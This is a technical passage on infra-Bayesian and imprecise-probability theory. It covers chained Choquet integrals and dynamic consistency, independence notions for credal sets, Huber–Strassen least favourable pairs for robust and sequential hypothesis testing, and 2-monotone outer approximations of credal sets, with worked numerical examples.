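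If K(x) is the same for every x, infra-Bayesian theory calls the result a *direct product*. It is a Choquet integral only if the first factor is an ordinary probability or the second is sharp. Even two tosses of a fair coin with 10% contamination don't give a Choquet integral, since each side has lower probability 0.45 and the formula gives a gap of 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

Ellsberg's urn shows that the convenient order can be the wrong one. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the ball is black and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is yellow and the coin lands tails. With the urn first, black and yellow are each worth 1/2, so the bet is worth (1/2)(2/3) = 1/3. With the coin first, the agent takes a separate worst case after heads and after tails, so the bet is worth 0. Only the coin-first version is a belief function, but it allows the contents of the urn to depend on the coin. If someone filled the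 urn beforehand and the toss is unrelated to its contents, 1/3 is the right answer.

### Sorting stage by stage

If each stage has a 2-monotone capacity, the chained value is a nested Choquet integral, even if no single capacity represents the whole chain. The agent computes it backward from the last stage. At each node, it sorts the payoffs once, computes the Choquet integral, and uses the result as a payoff at the preceding node.

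An agent wants the lowest probability of at least six heads in ten tosses of a coin with 10% contamination, where heads has probability between 0.45 and 0.55 on each toss, whatever came before. The tree of histories has 1,023 nodes at which a toss takes place, but only the numbers of tosses and heads so far matter, so the agent has just 55 cases to evaluate and sorts two numbers in each. The answer is about 0.26, compared with 0.38 for a coin known to be fair. A joint capacity would need a value for each of 2¹⁰²⁴ events, and by the condition above its Choquet integral still couldn't reproduce all the chained values.

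The recursion also finds the best plan. Where the agent has a choice, the node gets the highest value among the available actions, and the plan uses an action that achieves it. This plan is the best one because each stage is monotone, so raising the value of a later node never lowers the value of an earlier one.

This fits the infra-Bayesian update. After the first outcome x, the agent ranks its options by applying h to a function that equals K(x)(f) at x and a fixed payoff g on the branches that didn't happen. The result never falls when K(x)(f) rises, so g can change the updated values but can't reverse a ranking. The agent can therefore solve each branch without knowing the plan for the others. With a general credal set, it would need the whole plan to know g.

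### When the recursion gives the wrong answer

The recursion gives the right value for a credal set only if the set splits by stage. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, puts it back and draws again. The agent holds a ticket on black in the first draw and one on yellow in the second. If the urn stays the same, the expected payoff is t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 for every fraction t of black balls. The recursion gives 0 because it minimizes over urns separately for each draw, using an urn with no black balls for the first and one with no yellow balls for the second.

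Economists call a set that does split *rectangular*. It contains every distribution that combines the first-stage probabilities of one member with the conditional probabilities of any member after each first outcome. A semidirect product of crisp infradistributions has a rectangular credal set by construction. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) enlarges a set that isn't rectangular into one that is, without changing its conditional sets. An agent that updates every distribution in the enlarged set by Bayes' rule sticks to its plans, a result the paper derives from Epstein and Schneider.

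Making a credal set rectangular can discard information the agent has and change its preferences. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". The rectangular set combines these freely, so red now has a lower probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Bets I to IV are worth 1/9, 0, 1/3 and 0. The agent is consistent, but it now prefers III to IV, which reverses one of the two Ellsberg preferences that credal sets were meant to explain.

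Using the recursion without enlarging the set can be worse. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land before it bets on a ball from the urn. Winning bets on black or yellow pay 1.2, and a winning bet on red pays 1. The plan "black after heads, yellow after tails" wins with probability 1/3, so it is worth 0.4, while always betting on red is worth 1/3. But after either coin result, the planned bet has a worst-case expected value of 0, so the agent would switch to red. If it foresees this, it will accept an offer, made before the coin lands, that pays 1.1 whenever the plan would win. The offer is worth about 0.37, which is more than betting on red, but the plan would pay 1.2 in the same cases.

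*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) uses an urn and a coin in this way to show that a foresighted Choquet maximiser can choose a dominated strategy. According to the paper, backward induction is valid if the agent still finds its original plan optimal at every later node and chooses at each node as if the tree began there (separability). An agent that maximises a Choquet integral at each node satisfies separability but can fail to keep to its plan.

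The objective has to split too. When rewards add up, the agent can ignore what it has already earned, because a crisp K(x) satisfies K(x)(c + f) = c + K(x)(f). This identity fails for some other infradistributions. If a kernel counts losses double, a coming loss of 1 has value −2 on its own, but if the agent has just earned 1, the total payoff is 0 and so is its value. The agent then has to include its past earnings in the state. Similarly, a bonus for reaching six heads requires a running count. If the agent wants to keep the variance of its total reward low, no fixed payoff at the end of each history expresses that aim, so the agent has no final payoffs to work backward from.

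According to *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), preferences that are monotone, recursive and averse to uncertainty must be dynamic *variational preferences*, which are represented by the minimum, over probabilities, of an expected value plus a penalty. With payoffs measured in utility, these have the same form as C-additive infradistributions. The paper treats recursion as a law of iterated nonlinear expectations and gives a generalised form of rectangularity as a testable condition for dynamic consistency.

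### What "independent" can mean

With ordinary probabilities, two variables are independent if their joint distribution is the product of its marginals. For credal sets, there are several different notions of independence. Destercke's *Independence concepts in evidence theory* illustrates some of them with two urns of ten balls. The first has four red, two white and four unpainted balls, and the second has two red, three white and five unpainted. Someone draws a ball from each urn independently, and any unpainted ball drawn is then painted red or white by an unknown method. The table gives the lowest probability that the two balls end up the same colour, calculated here from the definitions.

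| Notion | Which joint distributions it allows | Same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | Products of one distribution from each set, and mixtures of these products | 0.32 |
| Epistemic independence | Those where learning either colour leaves the other within its original range | 0.27 |
| Epistemic irrelevance of the second ball to the first | Those where learning the second colour leaves the first within its range | 0.24 |
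| Epistemic irrelevance of the first ball to the second | Those where learning the first colour leaves the second within its range | 0.22 |
| Random set independence | The core of the belief function whose masses are products of the two sets of masses | 0.14 |
| Unknown interaction | All those with permitted marginals | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian direct product is epistemic irrelevance, which is why its order matters, and the free product is unknown interaction. The value 0.24 arises when the second urn's painter always uses white and the first urn's painter looks at the other ball and picks the opposite colour, so the colours match with probability 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2. Under random set independence, the painters can coordinate freely, so a match is certain only if both balls already had the same colour, which has probability 0.08 + 0.06. *Independence concepts in evidence theory* (Couso,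 2007) explicitly separates independence in drawing the balls from independence in painting them.

The name *strong* fits because strong independence implies epistemic independence but not the other way round (*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, 2014). *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) calls the lower expectation for epistemic independence the *independent natural extension* and describes it as the smallest of all independent products.

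Destercke (2013), in *Independence and 2-monotonicity*, finds that the main notions of independence usually don't preserve 2-monotonicity. The exception is random set independence, which Destercke extends to all 2-monotone lower probabilities. Similarly, Miranda and de Cooman, in *Epistemic independence in numerical possibility theory*, find that the usual rules for joining two possibility measures, by minimum or by product, are coherent only if one of the two takes just the values 0 and 1. That measure is then the upper probability of a sharp infradistribution.

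We can compare random set independence with the direct product directly. For belief functions with masses m₁ and m₂, the direct product is worth

Σ m₁(A) · min over x in A of [ Σ m₂(B) · (minimum of f(x, y) over y in B) ].

If we multiply the masses instead, the minimum over x moves inside the second sum, so each B can have its own worst x. This can lower the value but never raise it. The value stays the same if the order of the first outcomes from worst to best is the same for every y, as it is when f is the sum of a payoff that depends only on x and one that depends only on y. For such gambles, an agent can use the joint belief function without becoming more cautious.

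Epstein and Seo (2010), in *A de Finetti Theorem for Capacities*, report a theorem by Ghirardato that this product is the only rule for multiplying belief functions that always returns a belief function and satisfies a Fubini property, which concerns integrating over one variable at a time. They also describe a situation that suits the product. Different people toss the same coin, and the agent doesn't understand how their technique affects the results, so it can't rule out a connection between tosses. If heads and tails each have belief 0.4, the bets "both tosses agree" and "the tosses differ" are worth 0.32 each under this product, although together they pay 1 for certain.

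That reading doesn't suit every problem, and researchers still don't agree on a single notion of independence. Van Camp (2026), in *What is a good notion of independence for choice functions?*, starts from three plausible interpretations that coincide for ordinary positive probabilities.

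## Huber and Strassen: one test for all worst cases

A basic problem in statistics is to decide which of two known distributions, p₀ or p₁, produced an observation x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best tests choose p₁ when the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is above some threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms (choosing p₁ when p₀ is true) but more misses. In practice, people know each distribution only approximately, and a few corrupted observations can ruin a likelihood ratio test.

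Suppose instead that each hypothesis is a credal set, K₀ or K₁, such as a contamination set, with upper probabilities u₀ and u₁. A test that decides for K₁ on the event A has a false alarm probability of at most u₀(A) and a miss probability of at most u₁(Aᶜ). The distributions that attain these bounds may depend on A, so a statistician might need a different pair of distributions for every threshold. Huber and Strassen (1973) proved in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* that a single pair is enough when the upper probabilities are 2-alternating, or equivalently when the lower probabilities are 2-monotone.

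### The theorem

Let K₀ and K₁ be the cores of two 2-monotone capacities on a Polish space. Suppose also that when closed events shrink to an event F, their upper probabilities fall to the upper probability of F. (On a finite space, this is automatic.) Then there are distributions q₀ in K₀ and q₁ in K₁, with likelihood ratio π = q₁/q₀, such that for every t ≥ 0

q₀(π > t) = u₀(π > t) and q₁(π ≤ t) = u₁(π ≤ t).

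No member of K₀ makes high values of π more probable than q₀ does, and no member of K₁ makes low values more probable than q₁ does. The pair (q₀, q₁) is called *least favourable*. A test that compares π with a threshold has its worst false alarm probability at q₀ and its worst miss probability at q₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test whose false alarm probability under q₀ is no higher has a lower miss probability under q₁. Every such threshold test therefore has the lowest worst-case miss probability among tests whose worst-case false alarm probability is no higher than its own.

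*Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability* (Augustin, 1999) traces the theorem to two origins. Volker Strassen proved it in 1964 for belief functions on finite spaces and noticed a year later that 2-monotonicity was enough. Peter Huber had meanwhile correctly guessed the least favorable pair for contamination sets.

Many other neighbourhoods satisfy the 2-alternating inequality. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) lists those based on total variation and on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows a few observations to be arbitrary and the rest to be slightly off. It also shows that the inequality holds, under some conditions, when an adversary can move every data point by up to ε. The upper probability of A is then the original probability of being within ε of A. In random-set terms, this is the plausibility of A when the source reports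 a ball of radius ε around the true point.

### Why the tests fit together

The proof starts from a weighted sum of the two worst-case errors,

F_t(A) = t u₀(A) + u₁(Aᶜ).

Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, defines π directly through this sum, as a function for which the event {π > t} minimises F_t for every t. To see that such a function exists on a finite space, take s < t, and let A minimise F_s and B minimise F_t. Since u₀ and u₁ are 2-alternating and u₀(A∩B) ≤ u₀(B),

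F_s(A∪B) + F_t(A∩B) ≤ F_s(A) + F_t(B).

So A∪B also minimises F_s, and A∩B also minimises F_t. We can therefore choose a minimising event for each t so that the events shrink as t grows, and let π(x) be the value of t at which x leaves them.

Nested events have a common worst case under a 2-monotone capacity, so some q₀ in K₀ gives all the events {π > t} their highest probability, and some q₁ in K₁ does the same for their complements. Let L be the set of outcomes where π = t. Both {π > t} and {π ≥ t} minimise F_t, so F_t has the same value on both. Equating the two values gives q₁(L) = t q₀(L), so the likelihood ratio is t on average over L.

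We still have to divide the probability within L so that the ratio is t at every point. Adding any B inside L to {π > t} can't lower F_t, so t times the largest probability q₀ can give B is at least the smallest probability q₁ can give B. The upper bounds are submodular, so their Choquet integral is convex, while the integral of the lower bounds is concave and never larger. A linear function therefore fits between the two integrals, and we can use its values on single points for both q₁ and t q₀. An argument like Shapley's shows that the completed q₀ and q₁ lie in the cores.

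Another way to find π on a finite space is to look for the two most similar distributions. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) discusses the link between least favourable pairs and *f-divergences*, a family of measures of difference that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A least favourable pair minimises every f-divergence. If we know that such a pair exists, we can find π by minimising just one strictly convex f-divergence, since all of its minimisers have the same likelihood ratio.

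### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Let p₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on the outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and let each hypothesis be the contamination set with ε = 0.1. The upper probability of a non-empty event is then 0.9 times its original probability plus 0.1. Four events matter:

| Decide for K₁ on | F_t | Smallest when t is |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | t | below 0.35 |
| {2, 3} | 0.46t + 0.19 | between 0.35 and 1 |
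| {3} | 0.19t + 0.46 | between 1 and 2.84 |
| No outcome | 1 | above 2.84 |

The other four events are never better. Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 drop out at t = 0.19/0.54 ≈ 0.35, t = 1 and t = 0.54/0.19 ≈ 2.84. The least favourable pair is q₀ = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) and q₁ = (0.19, 0.27, 0.54), with all the contamination of p₀ on outcome 3 and all the contamination of p₁ on outcome 1.

The original ratios were 1/6, 1 and 6, so the extremes have moved towards 1 and the middle ratio hasn't changed. Huber's formula generalizes this to any p₀ and p₁ whose contamination sets don't overlap. In the formula, π is the ratio p₁/p₀, raised to a lower limit c′ where it is below c′ and reduced to an upper limit c″ where it is above c″. The limits are the values for which q₀ and q₁ each have total probability 1.

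*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) also gives formulas for two other neighbourhoods, the total-variation ball and *subtractive contamination*. The second contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1 + ε times its original probability, as can happen when some data go missing selectively. The set of distributions on 20 outcomes that give none of them more than 1/10 has this form, with ε = 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example. In each row, q₁ is q₀ in reverse order.

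| Neighbourhood with ε = 0.1 | q₀ | Ratios q₁/q₀ | 1/H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.17, 1, 6 | 2.4 |
| Subtractive | (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) | 0.20, 1, 5.09 | 2.9 |
| Contamination | (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) | 0.35, 1, 2.84 | 5.6 |
| Total variation | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.4, 1, 2.5 | 7.4 |

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√q₀(x) − √q₁(x))² over all outcomes. Up to a constant factor, 1/H² is the number of observations needed to keep the sum of the two worst-case errors below 1/10. By this measure, protecting against 10% contamination more than doubles the data needed.

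Clipping doesn't change which samples favour p₁ in this symmetric example, because both versions of the ratio depend only on how many more 3s than 1s the sample contains. Clipping matters much more when some outcome is nearly impossible under p₀. Suppose we split outcome 3 into a common part, with probability 0.099999 under p₀ and 0.5 under p₁, and a rare part, with probabilities 0.000001 and 0.1. The original ratios are about 5 and 100,000, and clipping reduces both to 2.84. If the data come from p₀ with all the contamination on the rare part, the logarithm of the original ratio averages +0.33 per observation, while the logarithm of the clipped ratio averages −0.37. With enough data, the ordinary test will almost certainly decide wrongly for p₁, and the clipped test will almost certainly decide correctly for p₀.

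The test depends on a good choice of ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues give examples on three outcomes where increasing ε by a vanishingly small fraction of itself multiplies the required number of observations by a polynomial factor. A test designed for an ε that is slightly too low can also fail completely, with worst-case errors that add up to almost 1. The type of neighbourhood matters less than these results might suggest, because up to constant factors, testing with a total-variation ball takes at least as many observations as testing with contamination at the same ε and no more than with contamination at 2ε.

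### Many observations

Most tests use many observations, but chaining 2-monotone capacities usually destroys 2-monotonicity, so we can't simply apply the theorem to the whole sample.

The pair (q₀, q₁) for one observation also works for the whole sample. For independent draws from q₀ or q₁, the likelihood ratio is the product of the values π(xᵢ), so the test compares the sum of their logarithms with a threshold. Suppose K₀ is true, and consider the last observation. Whatever the earlier sum, the chance of ending above the threshold is highest if the last observation comes from q₀. This highest chance increases with the earlier sum, so the same argument applies to the second-to-last observation, and so on back to the first. The worst false alarm probability therefore occurs when every observation comes from q₀, and the worst miss probability when every observation comes from q₁.

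Augustin states this result for independent products and explains that it relies on the pair being least favourable at every threshold. This is needed because the threshold that the last observation has to reach depends on the earlier observations.

The argument still holds if the distribution of each observation depends on the earlier observations, as long as that distribution stays in the set. In infra-Bayesian terms, the argument therefore covers the direct product of a crisp hypothesis with itself. Computing the lower expectation of a general gamble on the sequence still requires the stage-by-stage recursion, but for this test the worst case is independent draws from one fixed distribution.

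An even stronger adversary sees the whole sample before corrupting part of it. Vallinayagam and colleagues find that this adversary has about the same effect on the required sample size as a slightly larger ε.

### Choosing between two crisp hypotheses

The following translation into infra-Bayesian terms is derived here. Suppose an agent gives prior weight w to a crisp hypothesis h₀ and 1 − w to another, h₁. It will see one outcome x and then earn 1 if it names the true hypothesis. If its plan is to name h₁ on the event A, the plan is worth

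w h₀(1 on Aᶜ) + (1 − w) h₁(1 on A) = 1 − w u₀(A) − (1 − w) u₁(Aᶜ).

Maximising this is the same as minimising F_t with t = w/(1 − w). If both hypotheses are comonotone additive, the best plan is to name h₁ when π(x) is above t, as a Bayesian would with the same prior weights and the distributions q₀ and q₁. The weights only change the threshold, so the agent can compute q₀ and q₁ before choosing a prior.

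In the example with contamination, an agent that gives h₀ a prior weight above 0.74 will name h₀ whatever single outcome it sees. A Bayesian who took p₀ and p₁ to be exact would name h₁ after seeing outcome 3, even with a prior weight on h₀ of up to 0.86.

The agent gains nothing by randomising. Under a randomised plan, the agent names h₁ with probability φ(x). Because both lower expectations are Choquet integrals, the value of this plan is the average of the values of the plans "name h₁ when φ(x) ≥ s" over thresholds s between 0 and 1. At least one of these plans is therefore at least as good as the randomised plan.

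The same pair works when there are more than two actions, such as "order another test", if the payoff depends only on the action and on which hypothesis is true. As π(x) rises, a Bayesian who uses q₀ and q₁ switches to actions that pay more under h₁ and less under h₀. The payoff under h₀ therefore falls as π(x) rises, so its worst case is q₀. Similarly, the worst case under h₁ is q₁. No other plan does better against this pair. If payoffs also depend on x, this argument fails, and the worst case may be a different pair.

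### Sets that are not 2-monotone

For any two compact convex sets of distributions on a finite space, a minimax theorem still gives a worst-case pair for each prior weight, but there may be no single pair that works for every weight. For example, let K₀ be the credal set for the two coins that always match or always differ, and let K₁ contain a single distribution with probability 0.5 on two heads, 0.1 on two tails and 0.2 on each mixed result.

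If K₀ has prior weight w and t = w/(1 − w) is between 0.6 and 1.4, the least favourable member of K₀ gives a match probability of 1 − 0.4/t. This is 0.4 when w = 0.4 and 0.6 when w = 0.5. The critical decision at a low weight is whether to count two tails as evidence for K₀, and at a high weight it is whether to count two heads as evidence against it. The upper probabilities of "two heads" and "anything but two tails" are 1/2 and 1, but no single member of K₀ attains both.

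Huber and Strassen also proved a converse, which shows a sense in which 2-monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient. Let K₀ be the core of a coherent lower probability on a finite space. If K₀ and each single distribution outside it have a least favourable pair, the lower probability is 2-monotone. Lembcke extended this to Polish spaces in *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988). *Binary Experiments, Minimax Tests and 2-Alternating Capacities* (Bednarski, 1982) gives a related characterisation using pairs that are least informative for every decision between two hypotheses.

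Statisticians took the converse to mean that they had to use 2-monotone models. Augustin objects that the converse assumes a least favourable pair for every alternative, whereas a particular problem has only one alternative. For example, let K₀ contain the normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, and K₁ those with variance 1 and a mean between 2 and 3. The ratio of any two of these densities is monotone in x, so the distributions with means 1 and 2 are least favourable. Augustin notes that interval versions of the usual parametric families are coherent but generally not 2-monotone.

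We can also put neighbourhoods around such sets. Augustin (1999), in *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs*, proves that, under some conditions, we can then find the least favourable pair in two steps. We first find the pair for the original sets, then the pair for ordinary neighbourhoods around those two distributions. For the normal distributions, with a suitable combination of contamination and total variation, this means clipping the likelihood ratio between the distributions with means 1 and 2.

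If no pair works for every threshold, Augustin proposes finding one for the false alarm probability that the test is allowed to have. Such a pair exists under a continuity condition, and on a finite space, linear programming can find it. This also works for sets defined by finitely many restrictions on expected values, such as mean constraints. The price is that nobody had proved an equivalent of the result for repeated observations, so the size of the problem may grow quickly with the sample. (If a set is smaller than the core of its lower probability, there is another option. We can look for a least favourable pair between the cores, and if both members happen to lie in the original sets, the pair is least favourable for them too.)

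Sun and Ji generalize the hypotheses from sets of distributions to convex expectations, the counterparts of C-additive infradistributions, so each distribution contributes its error probability minus its penalty. For a given limit on the false alarm value, they prove that the best test is again an ordinary Neyman–Pearson test between two distributions. Because of the penalties, they can't find both distributions at once by the usual duality method, so they first find the one for the alternative and then, keeping it fixed, the one for the null hypothesis. An agent with C-additive hypotheses therefore knows what form its test should take, but it may have to find a new pair of distributions if the limit changes, because the pair depends on the limit.

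### Contamination on the real line

The continuity condition excludes the case that Huber started with. On the real line, the closed events [n, ∞) shrink to the empty event as n grows, but their upper probability under ε-contamination never falls below ε. The total-variation ball has the same problem. (This is also why neither neighbourhood has compact almost-support.)

For contamination, Huber's explicit formula gives the pair anyway. Bednarski (1981) treats a larger family of upper probabilities f(P(A)), with f concave. Suppose that p₀ and p₁ give probability zero to the same events and that, for both hypotheses, f(x) = 1 for some x < 1. Then no event with a very small but positive probability is the unique minimiser of F_t, because never deciding for K₁ would do at least as well. The same applies when the complement has a very small but positive probability. We can therefore lower f near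 0 so that it rises continuously from 0. The changed capacities satisfy the continuity condition, and their least favourable pairs also work for the original problem. This argument doesn't cover pure contamination, where f(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1.

Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen theorem*, found a more general solution. The theorem uses the topology of the space only through the continuity condition, so Buja replaces the topology with a compact one in which the common neighbourhoods satisfy that condition. This works for testing, where only the events matter, but it doesn't turn the contamination set into an infradistribution on the real line, because changing the topology also changes which functions are continuous.

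Later work uses the same kind of capacity for other robust methods. In *Robust nonparametric inference for the median under a new neighborhood*, Kakiuchi and Kimura define a three-parameter family that includes contamination, total variation and their combinations, and meets every Huber–Strassen condition except continuity. They use it for a test of the median that counts the observations above a given value. To maintain the test's error rate under ε-contamination, they set the chance that an observation falls on the less likely side to (1 − ε)/2 instead of 1/2. For a total-variation ball of radius δ, they use (1 − 2δ)/2.

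### Sequential tests as bets

Recent work uses least favourable pairs to test a hypothesis while data are still arriving. The basic tool is an *e-variable* for K₀, a non-negative payoff E(x) whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in K₀. We can think of it as a bet against K₀ that costs 1. Suppose a gambler stakes all their money on such a bet at each observation. If K₀ is true, they can't expect to gain, and the chance that their capital ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α. The test rejects K₀ as soon as the capital reaches that level. It remains valid however often someone looks at the data and whenever they decide to stop.

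If (q₀, q₁) is a least favourable pair, π is an e-variable for K₀. Among the members of K₀, q₀ gives π its highest expected value, which is exactly 1. As a bet, π also maximises the worst-case expected logarithm of the gain over K₁. This expectation is smallest under q₁, where it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q₁‖q₀), and no e-variable can do better against q₁. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal e-variables under constraints*, describe this result and extend it to bets with further requirements, such as an upper limit on the payoff or only two possible payoffs. In many cases, the best restricted bet is a transformation of π, so there is no need to look for a new pair.

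In the contamination example, the guaranteed growth is 0.37 per observation, compared with 0.90 if p₀ and p₁ are exactly right. Reaching a factor of 20, which corresponds to α = 0.05, takes roughly eight observations instead of three or four.

Huber's 1965 sequential test stops when the product of the clipped ratios leaves a fixed range, but he didn't explain how to choose the range for a given error rate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, solve this by dividing the clipped ratio for contamination sets by a bound on its expected value over the larger total-variation ball, which makes it an e-variable. In the example, this bound is 1.044, so the extra protection reduces the capital by about 4% at each step. They also allow the contamination of each observation to depend on all the earlier data, and p₀ and p₁ to be families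 of distributions before contamination.

If the alternative is a single distribution, one can bet against a general credal set K₀ without a least favourable pair. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024) proves that a bet with the highest expected logarithm always exists in this case, with no assumptions on K₀. For the two coins, the best bet pays 5/3 on two heads, 1/3 on two tails and 1 on each mixed result. Its expected value is 1 whether the tosses always match or always differ, and its growth under the alternative is 0.15 per observation. One distribution in K₀ is enough because the bet only has to maximise the expected logarithm, rather than be optimal at every threshold.

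A test built for the worst case may be slow when the true distribution is easier to detect. Suppose K₀ is the total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the data come from (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5 from the total-variation row of the table give a growth of 0.89 per observation. A gambler who knew the true distribution could use the ratios 0.02, 0.033 and 4.9 and get a growth of 1.48.

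*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method that approaches this higher rate without knowing the alternative. Before each observation, the method estimates the distribution from the earlier data, divides the estimate by the centre of the ball, and clips the result so that it is an e-variable for the whole ball. Estimation errors can slow the growth but can't make the test invalid. With three outcomes and 1,000 observations, the expected logarithm of the capital is at most 13.1 below that of the gambler who knows the true distribution, which is about 1,484 in this example. With d outcomes, updating the bet takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

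## Replacing a general set by a capacity

Sorting gives exact worst cases only when a credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity, and many credal sets are not. An agent whose credal set K is not such a core can still sort if it replaces K with a larger set that is. An *outer approximation* of K, or enclosure, is a 2-monotone capacity Q whose core contains K.

Enclosing K in the core of Q keeps the agent's guarantees valid, though it may weaken them. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so the Choquet integral with respect to Q never exceeds the lower expectation h over K. If the true distribution lies in K, it also lies in the core of Q, so a true infra-Bayesian model stays true.

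Fitting a capacity inside K discards distributions that the agent considers possible, and one of these may be the true one. The loss is large for the two coins that always match or always differ, because only single distributions fit inside their credal set. That set is a segment, along which the probability s of a match runs from 0 to 1. If s is restricted to the range from s₁ to s₂, each coin has probability exactly 1/2 of heads, "at least one head" has lower probability 1 − s₂/2, and "two heads" has lower probability s₁/2. 2-monotonicity requires the last two numbers to add up to at least 1, so s₁ = s₂. An agent that picked s = 1/2 would pay up to 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coins match, although they may never match.

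To find an enclosure, we only need the lower probabilities v(A) of events under K, because every member of K satisfies Q's bounds exactly when Q(A) ≤ v(A) for every A. *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (Montes, Miranda and Vicig, 2018) uses this to reduce the problem for gambles to the one for events. If v is 2-monotone, it is the best enclosure, even if K is smaller than the core of v. This covers every credal set on three outcomes, including the one given by the mean constraint. With four or more outcomes, v may not be 2-monotone, and we may have to choose between several enclosures.

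### The linear programme

An enclosure Q is *undominated* if no other 2-monotone capacity lies between Q and v. Bronevich and Augustin studied these enclosures earlier, calling them "Pareto optimal", and gave two algorithms for finding them. They also showed that every undominated enclosure is a mixture of extreme ones.

Montes and colleagues use linear programming instead. The variables are the masses m(A) of Q, one for each non-empty event, so Q(E) is the sum of m(A) over all A inside E. The programme minimises

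Σ ( v(E) − Q(E) ), over all events E,

subject to four kinds of constraint:

- The masses add up to 1.
- Every single point has non-negative mass.
- For every event A and any two points in it, the masses of the sets inside A that contain both points add up to at least 0.
- Q(E) ≤ v(E) for every event E.

The second and third constraints make Q 2-monotone, and the fourth makes it an enclosure. The objective, a distance proposed by Baroni and Vicig, is the total imprecision that Q adds. Complete ignorance satisfies all the constraints, and the possible masses form a closed and bounded set, so an optimal solution always exists. This solution is undominated because any other capacity between Q and v would have a smaller sum.

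The programme may have many optimal solutions, since the sum is the same whether one event loses 0.2 or two events lose 0.1 each. It also grows quickly, from 44 constraints for four outcomes to about 51 million for 20.

Undominated enclosures never change the lower probability of a single outcome. Suppose an enclosure Q had Q({x}) < v({x}). We could raise Q({x}) to v({x}), and for every larger event A containing x, raise Q(A) to v({x}) + Q(A∖{x}) wherever it was lower. Montes and colleagues check that the result is still 2-monotone. It also never exceeds v, because v(A) ≥ v({x}) + v(A∖{x}). So Q was dominated. A similar argument shows that the upper probabilities of single outcomes don't change either. Information can therefore be lost only on events that have at least two outcomes and leave out at least two.

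If the agent cares about one of these events, A, it can add the constraint Q(A) = v(A). The programme still has a solution, because putting mass v(A) on A and the rest on the whole space satisfies every constraint. The optimal solutions are still undominated.

### Many best enclosures for two coins

In the four-point example, let E = {1a, 2a} be heads on the first toss and F = {1a, 2b} heads on the second. Both have lower probability 1/2, as do their complements. Any enclosure Q satisfies

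Q(E) + Q(F) ≤ Q(E∪F) + Q(E∩F) ≤ 1/2 + 0.

Since v(E) + v(F) = 1, the losses for these two events sum to at least 1/2. The same argument applies to their complements, so the total loss is at least 1.

*On the selection of an optimal outer approximation of a coherent lower probability* (Miranda, Montes and Vicig, 2021) lists all the enclosures that reach this minimum. There is one for each α between 0 and 1/2, which puts mass α on each of F and its complement, and mass 1/2 − α on each of E and its complement. With α = 0, the first toss is fair and nothing is known about the second. With α = 1/2, it's the other way round, and the remaining enclosures are mixtures of these two. They are all belief functions, and none dominates another, because raising Q(F) lowers Q(E).

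| Payoff | Lower expectation over K | Mass 1/4 on each of the four pairs (α = 1/4) | Mass 1/2 on {1a, 2a} and {1b, 2b} (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on E | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ticket on F | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ticket on "at least one head" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Number of heads, 1_E + 1_F | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For any enclosure Q, the Choquet integral of the number of heads is Q(E∪F) + Q(E∩F), which is at most 1/2. The two values of 1/2 come from different worst cases. With α = 0, the first toss is fair and the second always lands tails, while with α = 1/4, each toss lands heads with probability 1/4.

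Two enclosures used together can recover what each loses alone. K is the intersection of the cores for α = 0 and α = 1/2, so the agent can value the ticket on E with one and the ticket on F with the other, which gives the correct total of 1. This is the rule for intersections, where the agent looks for the best way to split a gamble. For every event, some undominated enclosure keeps the event's exact value, so the core of v is always an intersection of cores of 2-monotone capacities, although the agent may need many of them.

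### Other ways to choose

Minimising the sum of squared gaps gives a unique, undominated answer. Montes and colleagues compare the two objectives on the credal set spanned by (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4), (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.5). The linear programme reduces the lower probabilities of two pairs of outcomes by 0.1 each, for a total of 0.2. The quadratic programme reduces those of five pairs by at most 0.06 each, but the total rises to 0.24. Montes and colleagues prefer the linear objective because it measures imprecision in the usual way, as the gap between upper and lower probability. Miranda and colleagues combine the two by choosing, among the linear programme's solutions, the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the coins, this gives α = 1/4, which treats the two tosses alike.

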